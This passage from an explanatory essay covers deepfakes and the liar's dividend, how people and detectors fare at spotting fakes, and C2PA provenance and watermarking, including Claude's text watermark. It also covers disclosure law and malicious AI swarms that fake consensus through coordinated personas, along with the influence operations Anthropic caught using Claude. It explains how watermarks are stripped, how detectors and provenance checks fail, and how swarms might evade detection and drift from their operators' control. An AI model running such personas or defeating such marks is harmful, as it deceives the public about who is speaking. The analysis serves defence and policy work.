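
The 5% is the most doubtful number in the example. The ratio depends on how often people forge such videos, which may be much less often than they could. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga allow that deepfakes may make false positives more likely, but argue that the threat could still be negligible. This is surely right for a video of a stranger's birthday party, because nobody gains by faking one. It is much less convincing for a video of a candidate in the last week of a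 campaign. Rini imagines that a tape emerges late in the 2020 campaign in which Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. Although she is no fan of Trump and thinks he is capable of this, she would seriously doubt the tape because so many people would have had a motive to fake it.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini is concerned less with any single video than with how recordings help keep ordinary speech reliable. Most of what we know comes from what other people tell us, and she argues that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" for it. Sometimes they correct a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, and more importantly in her view, the possibility of being recorded gives people a reason to be truthful and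 careful about public events, even if no one ever plays a tape.

She fears a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone plausibly claims that a recording that should have settled the matter is forged. After enough of these, a recording would be just another piece of testimony, and its credibility would depend on the reputation of whoever supplied it. Recordings could then no longer be used to check testimony, and people would have less reason to speak carefully. She admits that this is speculative.

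Habgood-Coote replies that recordings never had the independence Rini describes. People who trust a news photograph rely on the practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on the norms that govern it. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks people still trust photographs despite digital editing because manipulation is unprofessional and editors punish it. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* was already asking who could trust a photograph again. American newspapers faked pictures freely around 1900. People came to trust news photographs when photographers made "faker" an insult and built a professional identity on not faking pictures. On this view, deepfakes make an already imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, and the remedy depends as much on norms as on software.

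This history is good evidence that institutions can restore trust in a medium that anyone can fake. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for anonymous clips on messaging apps, whose makers have no professional reputation to lose. Habgood-Coote also relied on the poor quality of deepfakes at the time, such as the 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky with his head off-centre on his neck. That part of the argument is weaker now that deepfakes are more convincing.

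Fallis and Habgood-Coote both describe video evidence as losing some of its value, while Rini expects a change in the kind of evidence it is. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because the likelihood ratio has always varied from clip to clip. A clip from a named journalist who can show the original file may keep a ratio near 500, while the ratio for an anonymous clip may fall to 10. Signed metadata, which records where a file came from, is meant to help more clips keep a high ratio.

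### Crying deepfake

The liar's dividend, a term coined by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the benefit a wrongdoer gets from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. A false claim of forgery can have serious consequences whether or not the people making it are lying. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from view. When he appeared in a video, some opponents said it was computer-generated and that he was dead. The video was probably real, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed military coup.

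In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the effect in five experiments on 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw an invented reply calling the story false. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

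When the scandal was reported in text, the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations with the first reply and 0.21 with the second. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose slightly even among members of the opposing party. Lying also raised support more than apologising did, though a fact-check could remove the gain.

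When the scandal came as video, only one of four comparisons showed a significant effect, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from blaming opponents. This would be expected if viewers thought video was much harder to fake than text. However, the last of these experiments ran in November 2022, before video generators worked well. The wording may also have mattered, because the politician simply denied the written stories but had to claim that someone had made the effort to deepfake the videos.

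It is less clear why the lie works. In the fifth experiment, which measured belief most directly, 44% of those who saw no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no significant change in belief. None of the studies that measured trust in the media found that the lie reduced it, which is some evidence against the broad collapse that Rini fears, at least from a single lie.

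*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find that politicians benefited from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people in a German-language sample, mostly students, watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring through a speech. They then read either an apology from the politician or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the leadership ability of the two politicians used in the study at 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed the video was a deepfake, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

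This gap overstates how much the politician gains by lying. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so part of the gap is probably damage done by the apology, and the study had no group in which the politician kept quiet for comparison. Only about a sixth of the gap came from people's belief that someone had tampered with the video. Still, the deepfake claim raised that belief by around a point on another seven-point scale, which is the more worrying result because the footage was real.

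A false claim of forgery can help the person making it even when it doesn't convince those deciding the case. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who says that the audio of an unlawful order is a clone. The judges may eventually reject the claim, but it can still delay the trial, force an expensive dispute between experts, and give supporters outside the court something to repeat.

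### Telling real from fake

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can spot fake videos by eye. They used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 fakes matching 271 real five-second clips, each showing one person speaking. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled muted clips as real or fake in 232 sessions. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips but caught 52.6% of the fakes. In two other collections, made with mostly older techniques, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

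Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study did somewhat better than guessing. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, which the study describes as near chance, but they called only 24% of the real clips fake, and someone guessing would call both kinds fake equally often. Even so, their verdicts were weak evidence. They judged 76.0% of real clips and 47.4% of fake clips to be real, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If half of all clips were fake, one that looked real to a viewer would be real only about 62% of the time.

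Detection rates varied widely by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1, and 25.2% of those that the open model LTX 2.3 built from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they evidently could not tell the LTX clips from real footage. They caught between 42% and 50% of the clips from three face-swapping programs (HifiFace, InSwapper and SimSwap), though each of these figures is based on fewer than 50 answers.

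Detection software did no better. The usual score for a detector is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. Nine published detectors, all trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, scored 76% to 94% on one of the older collections and 44% to 70% on the new one. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of them on clips from a single open generator, its score on Veo rose from 77% to 96%, but its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. A detector therefore needs a constant supply of new examples, and a forger can look for a generator whose fakes it detects poorly.

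*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports a much higher human score of 93% on the same measure, well ahead of the software. But this is a group's score, calculated by averaging different people's ratings of each video, which partly cancels out individual errors. People also caught only about 71% of the fakes in that study. Asking several people is a sensible precaution, and adding software may help further, because people and detectors fail on different clips. For example, three of the detectors did fairly well on the LTX clips that no viewer could reliably identify as fake.

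Listeners can be fooled both about whether a voice is AI-generated and about whose voice it is. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites work by Barrington and colleagues in which people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), which had 1,290 listeners, people judged a clone to be its source speaker less often, roughly 60% of the time. Even the lower rate is high enough to be useful to a criminal who can make a hundred calls.

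People's accuracy in detecting voice deepfakes varies widely across studies. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%, but one found only 16% for recordings that mix real and fake speech. Listeners do better in their native language, and training can help.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls, which are closer to what people actually face. The 22 participants were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with moderate or high confidence. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices could imitate. The sample is small, and the human clips came from two men reading a script with every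 "um" written in, which may be why they sounded artificial.

Recognising a fake doesn't undo all of its effects either. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, compared a deepfake, a cheapfake and a video in a false context, all showing the same politician with the same false message. Participants gave the deepfake and the cheapfake little credence, yet both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also damaged the politician's image. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from an experiment on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Rini quotes a Reddit user who in 2018 asked for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, explaining that it would finish his reputation even though everyone would know it was fake.

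### Where the harm is well documented

Impersonation fraud has some of the clearest evidence, because payments are recorded. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a 2019 voice scam that took €220,000 from an energy firm. In 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had paid out HK$200 million (about US$25 million) after a video call on which the other people were deepfakes. We know much less about how common such fraud is. Victims who believed the caller seldom have a recording, so investigators often can't tell whether they heard a cloned voice, a good mimic or a bad line.

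Fake sexual images are also well documented, and they were the first mass use of the technology. The security firm Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, nearly twice as many as earlier that year, and 96% were pornographic. That count is far too old to indicate today's volume. Most of the harm from these images doesn't depend on deceiving anybody, since the person shown suffers even if every viewer knows the images are fake. The harm is therefore only partly an epistemic risk, and a framework that treated the images purely as misinformation would miss most of it.

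There is good evidence that people have tried to influence elections with fakes, but very little evidence that the fakes had an effect. In January 2024, just before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The US Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Biden won the primary, and nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Schiff and colleagues also mention deepfakes that discouraged voters in an Indian election. Investigators rarely know who saw or heard such a fake or what those people would have done otherwise, so they can rarely prove that it changed a result.

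Wars produce many fakes and make them hard to check. In the crude video of 2022, a fake Zelensky called for Ukraine to surrender to Russia, and there is no sign that it worked. People also mistake real videos for fakes. The encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend* cites reporting in *The New York Times* that AI-generated videos were so common during the 2026 Iran war that people thought a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was fake.

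*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people decided what to believe during the war in Sudan. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a fake recording of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, and accused him of ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most people who replied distrusted the recording, largely because it clashed with their politics. Distrust of the person who posted it accounted for 37% of the reasons they gave, and support for al-Burhan or his army for 15.1%. Some people believed the recording was real but still rejected the story that came with it. People who dismiss a fake out of loyalty to the general would presumably dismiss a genuine recording too, so although they avoided a false belief, they are no better at finding out what he did.

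## Proving where content and accounts come from

Neither people nor software can reliably spot a good fake by examining it, so much current effort goes into recording where content comes from when someone makes it. Provenance is verifiable information about a piece of content's origin and how it was changed. It can be supplied through signed metadata, which is a tamper-evident record attached to a file, or through a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself.

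### Signed metadata

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture does. It puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the manifest with a secret key. When an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a signed entry describing the crop. A news site or checking tool can then confirm that the signature is intact, that the signer's certificate is on a trusted list, and that the hash matches the picture. AI image generators can also attach manifests that label an image as synthetic.

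A successful check of a file's manifest shows that the file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the signed statements can still be false. The check also can't show that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of actors pretending to exchange a bribe. The manifest therefore strengthens a picture as evidence only as far as the viewer has reason to trust the signer.

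A missing manifest shows almost nothing about whether a file is genuine. Most genuine files never had one, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the manifest.

The chain can also break while the manifest is still attached. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. In one of its examples, a user got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google Pixel phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without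 a warning. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file was the same.

Two of these weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. The standard makes checks for revoked certificates optional and lets camera makers leave location data outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues propose ways to protect privacy without these gaps, and the January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until the remaining weaknesses are fixed.

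### Watermarks

Watermarking software changes an image's pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching decoder can read. The pattern usually carries an identification number, and it can survive changes that would strip a manifest. Audio and video watermarks work similarly. Google's SynthID covers text, images, audio and video, according to United Nations University.

A text watermark lies in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks among them at random. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the method Anthropic has adopted for new Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A secret key, combined with the last few words, replaces the usual source of randomness. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can test whether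 the word choices match it.

In a simplified version, the key gives each candidate word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin, and the model picks words with a 1 more often. Unmarked text would get a 1 about half the time. Suppose marked text gets a 1 70% of the time. A marked passage with 20 free choices would then have about 14 ones, and unmarked text would have at least 14 by luck about 6% of the time. With 200 choices, marked text would have about 140 ones, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 100 million tries. Detection is therefore weak for short passages, and for code and plain facts, where the model has few free choices.

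A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text, because another company's model may have written it or someone may have reworded Claude's output.

Watermarks can also be removed from images and audio. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, cites 2025 research that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality. Removal is harder to prevent when the detector is public, because a forger can keep altering a file until the detector stops finding the mark. C2PA doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check a signature without being able to forge it, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains.

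Many developers want to combine the two methods, so that a watermark leads back to a stored copy of a lost manifest. Young and colleagues assessed 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that can match a file to a similar one in a database). Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin, and in all of them either the attached manifest passed every check or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. For these ratings, the researchers assumed that the content had been made and signed online in a secure data centre. An ordinary offline camera can't provide the same confidence without special security hardware.

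Accurate provenance records can also mislead people. In one attack that Young and colleagues describe, someone takes a genuine photograph, makes a trivial change with an AI tool, and gets an accurate signed record that AI edited the picture. If a website shortens this to "AI-generated", a wrongdoer can use the official-looking label to dismiss real evidence. A website could prevent the confusion by showing the original and marking the edited area.

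Whether viewers see provenance information depends on the platform. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that most large social networks rely on users to declare AI-generated content, though Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have also adopted C2PA. Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in very different ways. A photograph can therefore reach most of its viewers without any provenance information, even if the camera recorded it perfectly.

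### What labels do to belief

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested what happens when the labels do appear. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts made true or false claims and had human-made or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last group saw the wrong labelling on a third of the posts.

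When a false claim came with an AI image, people rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But people who saw labels were also less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They apparently took the label as a judgment of the claim, when it described only the image. Overall, they were slightly worse than people who saw no labels at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was barely significant.

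The participants went on relying on labels even when many were wrong, so an AI fake that escapes labelling probably gains credibility. Suppose that 95% of AI-made videos carry a label, but only 30% of those made to deceive do, because their makers remove it, and that genuine videos never carry one. A viewer who knows only the 95% figure will think a genuine video is 20 times as likely as an AI-made one to lack a label. But a genuine video is only about 1.4 times as likely as a deceptive one to lack a label. Wider labelling of harmless content could therefore make the remaining fakes more convincing, unless people learn that a missing label means little.

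Labels also do little to make messages less persuasive, though they may make people trust the source less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The message was about equally persuasive whether they were told that an AI wrote it, told that a human expert wrote it, or told nothing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative British sample rated a labelled article as less accurate, but the label had limited other effects.

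A label that warns of possible deception addresses the harm more directly than one that marks content as AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but that warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. But warnings require someone to judge the content, which is slower and more contentious than reading a mark in a file.

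### Knowing who is speaking

People need to know where callers and accounts come from, as well as files. The simplest measure is disclosure, where an AI system tells people that it is an AI. EU law has required this since August 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the duty covers AI agents intended to interact with people. An account that says it is an AI almost certainly is one, but an account that doesn't could be a person or an AI, because a fraudster will tell the system not to disclose.

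An agent identifier would be a signed credential that an agent presents when it contacts a website or a person. It could name the developer and whoever is responsible for the agent, and tell the recipient where to report misconduct. Like a C2PA signature, it would show who vouches for the agent but not whether the agent is honest. It wouldn't expose agents whose operators leave it out, but a bank could refuse instructions from any agent without one.

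The main privacy objection is that a fixed identifier could let websites track everything a person's agent does. An operator could reduce this risk by using a different identifier with each site, while a registrar kept a record linking those identifiers to a responsible party and released it only under legal process. However, someone might steal that record, or a government might demand it. Identifiers could also exclude people, for example if sites accepted only agents from large companies or blocked agents that disabled people use to operate websites. Open registration would help with the first problem, and accessibility rules with the second.

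A personhood credential proves that an account belongs to a human. An issuer checks, perhaps with a passport or an in-person appointment, that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use a cryptographic proof to show a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a code that is the same each time that person uses the site but different on every other site. The website can therefore limit each person to one account without learning their name or linking their accounts elsewhere.

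A valid credential shows that a person is behind the account, but not that the person writes the posts. Holders can let an AI agent use their account, and poor or careless ones may rent out their credentials. Credentials mainly make it harder to create fake accounts in bulk, since someone who wants 10,000 fake citizens on a petition site needs 10,000 credentials instead of one computer. A missing credential doesn't show whether a user is human.

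Critics worry that such a system would end anonymity in practice. With a well-designed proof, the issuer and the website cannot identify the user even by working together, but this protection fails if the website also requires a phone number or if a government controls the only issuer. Exclusion is at least as serious a danger, because refugees may have no documents and dissidents may reasonably fear any register. Several independent issuers with different kinds of checks would reach more people, but would also let one person collect several credentials. A site could tolerate this, because a few accounts per person is still far fewer than a machine can open.

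Supporters can also reply that credentials should be optional. This is convincing for a public consultation, where the purpose is to count people and officials can offer a paper form, but much less so for a social network that shows unverified users' posts to hardly anyone. Young and colleagues similarly warn that as signed media become common, viewers may distrust genuine images of atrocities from people who had no camera that could sign them.

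### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places separate duties on those who provide AI systems and those who use them to publish. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and that an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this grace period has ended and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

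Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly, though artistic and satirical works can use a less obtrusive label. AI-generated text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, even this text needs no label if a human has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

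The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It generally requires signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's metadata requirements.

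Signatories must also provide detectors, usually free of charge. Because text detectors give less reliable results, signatories may restrict them to verified experts such as journalists and researchers, which may leave ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious article. Social networks and search engines that sign are only "encouraged" to preserve the metadata, so the weakest part of the chain remains largely unchanged.

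According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but the legal duty applies to companies whether or not they sign.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further on platforms and cameras. Young and colleagues, who summarised the law in January 2026 while amendments were still under discussion, list these duties:

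| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | AI providers | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible label, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

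The law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues think marks this durable are unachievable. They also warn that platforms may display older, unsigned kinds of metadata, which anyone can edit.

China regulated earlier, with rules on "deep synthesis" that require providers to mark AI-generated content, keep logs and put conspicuous labels on content that might mislead the public. The rules also prohibit anyone from removing the labels. Newer labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content that lacks them.

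Marking duties are hardest to enforce against open models, which people can download and modify. A developer may build in a watermark, but a user who controls the software can often switch it off. The EU code asks developers of open-source systems only to tell users to leave metadata in place. California's duty on hosting sites could make unmarked models harder to find but won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

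## Coordinated AI agents and false consensus

People judge a claim partly by how many others accept it, which badly misleads them when those others are all fake personas controlled by one operator. AI has made such personas much cheaper to run.

### Why false consensus works

In an invented example, ten residents post that a factory is polluting a river, and each post has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. As with the reports about the mayor, the posts' combined weight depends on whether they are independent. If they are, their combined ratio is about 58, and a reader who started at odds of 1 to 20 should be about 74% sure. If one operator runs all ten accounts, the posts carry no more weight than one post, and the reader should be only about 7% sure. They carry no weight if the operator would have told the same story about a clean factory.

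Even a slight suspicion that the accounts are fake is costly. Suppose each independent resident would report pollution with a probability of 60% if the factory pollutes and 40% if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a single operator, no more reliable than one resident, speaks through all ten accounts. The likelihood ratio of ten matching reports is then:

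(0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.6) ÷ (0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 2.9

The ratio falls from 58 to 2.9 because ten independent people with such weak evidence would all agree only about 0.6% of the time, even if the factory did pollute, whereas one operator's personas agree whenever the operator wants. Residents with a genuine complaint therefore lose most of their credibility once readers think fake accounts are even slightly likely. This calculation simplifies how real crowds behave, since people who disagree may not post, but suspicion weakens a real crowd's evidence too.

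Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*, that people base their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. A swarm's operator could plant the same message in communities that normally disagree, so that opposing sides appear to have reached the same view independently. Real users then repeat the message, and each repetition looks like further confirmation.

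Journalists, election monitors and officials often use social media to gauge public opinion. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that these groups, like the public, may mistake a manufactured consensus for a national one. An operation could then affect policy without persuading many voters.

### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

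1. The agents keep lasting identities and remember past exchanges.
2. They work towards a common goal but vary what they write and how they write it.
3. They adjust in real time to the responses of people and platforms.
4. They need very little human supervision.
5. They can operate on more than one platform.

A traditional botnet also coordinates many accounts, but the accounts follow rigid scripts and repeat the same material. A paid troll operation can maintain distinct personas and argue with whoever replies, but people do the work, so its size depends on its payroll.

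Campaigners who use AI differ from a swarm of AI agents because real people hold the opinions. If 500 members of a farmers' union each ask a chatbot to polish a letter to a minister, the letters may look alike, but each still gives a real farmer's opinion. If the union's press officer invents the 500 farmers, the letters mislead the minister about how many people are speaking, even if everything else in them is accurate. A swarm can deceive people in the same way while making only true statements about its subject.

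Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat the defining properties of AI swarms as matters of degree and sort AI-assisted operations into four levels. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate their messages. At the second, people still largely direct networks of distinct personas. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to what works. At the fourth, which is speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and predict that mixed teams of people and AI will come first.

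### Five advances, with uneven evidence

Schroeder and colleagues name five technical advances that could make swarms effective. The best documented is AI's ability to pass for a person in writing. They cite research in which AI-written falsehoods seemed more human than those written by people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe a real state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. But they caution that grammatical text isn't necessarily persuasive, and that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English.

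AI agents can now also stay active around the clock. Agents that run for long periods and keep a memory already exist, and some influence operations use them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms embedded in a community for long enough could alter its language, symbols and identity, though nobody has yet observed this.

AI can also map social networks and identify the communities most open to a message. Operators already use AI to sort voters and profile individuals. Agents that pick a community, join it and win followers without human direction have so far been predicted more than observed.

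The evidence that agents can coordinate without constant instructions comes mostly from simulations. Schroeder and colleagues cite work by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) on how groups of language-model agents form shared norms and can tip from one norm to another. They infer that a swarm might drift from its operator's rules, making it harder to control and trace. According to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, simulations by Orlando and colleagues and by Olejnik and colleagues (both 2026) demonstrate components that could let automated campaigns coordinate personas and adapt to feedback. Olejnik's experiments also showed that small, freely available models on ordinary hardware can cheaply write short political messages in a given persona's voice.

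This evidence doesn't show how a swarm would affect a real audience. Simulated users can't lose interest and leave the app, and writing posts is only part of the cost of a campaign. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that these small models haven't been tested in coordinated real-world campaigns. An experiment with a covert swarm on a live social network would be more informative, but it would deceive people who hadn't agreed to take part.

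The most speculative advance is self-optimisation. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms that run millions of small tests and spread the winning messages at machine speed. This is partly plausible, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a chatbot more persuasive by choosing its responses according to their predicted effect. But those predictions were based on opinions that people had reported to the researchers. A swarm would mostly see likes and replies, which are a poor guide to whether anyone has changed their mind.

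### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators seldom know what an influence operation was trying to achieve, and they can't poll its audience before and after. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) therefore rates operations by how far their content spreads, which outsiders can observe. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this scale.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example from before generative AI |
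|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A 2017 Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting community | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only audience was its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news media reported it |
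| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks offering to host emails that Russian intelligence stole from US Democrats in 2016 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair over those emails |

A rating indicates only an operation's potential impact at one moment, and it can later fall. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll operation in St Petersburg, shows how much spread and effect can differ. Nimmo puts its work in late 2016 at the top of the scale, and up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen its posts. But Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of its 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and that the campaign had no detectable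 effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues don't regard the agency as a complete failure, because it also wanted to spread distrust. They use it to illustrate the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the result may have been weak for another reason, that most people never saw the posts or didn't care about them, and more labour would do much less to change that.

The scale is poorly suited to operations that don't seek a large audience. A persona that befriends one legislator's adviser might never be rated above Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues for measures that also cover individual conversations with AI and integration into communities. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened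 otherwise. That is the right standard in principle, though investigators can rarely apply it while an operation is running.

### The operations that developers have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The largest by output was a network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. It rewrote some stories in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic believes the network worked for whoever was paying. Anthropic found little observable engagement from real readers and rated the operation Category Two.

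Another commercial operation sold election manipulation in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. The platform controlled about 1,000 fake accounts, ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators also wrote dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. One request was for a million artificial views to support the sitting prime minister. The platform's own dashboard recorded engagement in the millions, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures and again rated the operation Category Two.

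In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up in 2017. The reports favoured Russia, attacked France and appeared to be the work of local journalists. Claude also drafted staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. It refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Local news outlets carried the station's content. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

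The radio operation reached real listeners because it had a radio station to broadcast its content. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was the most widely used source of news. Anthropic similarly found that operations reached the largest genuine audiences when state media distributed their content. Most of the other material drew little or no authentic engagement.

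That finding needs some caution because Anthropic often bans an operation before it can build an audience, and it can't track content once it leaves Claude. It also can't observe operators who never use its models or who evade detection. Still, the pattern isn't new. OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its first influence report, in 2024, above Category Two. A Russian operation with an AI newsreader had only 172 followers on its main X account in August 2025, and OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared its YouTube videos or that news media had cited them.

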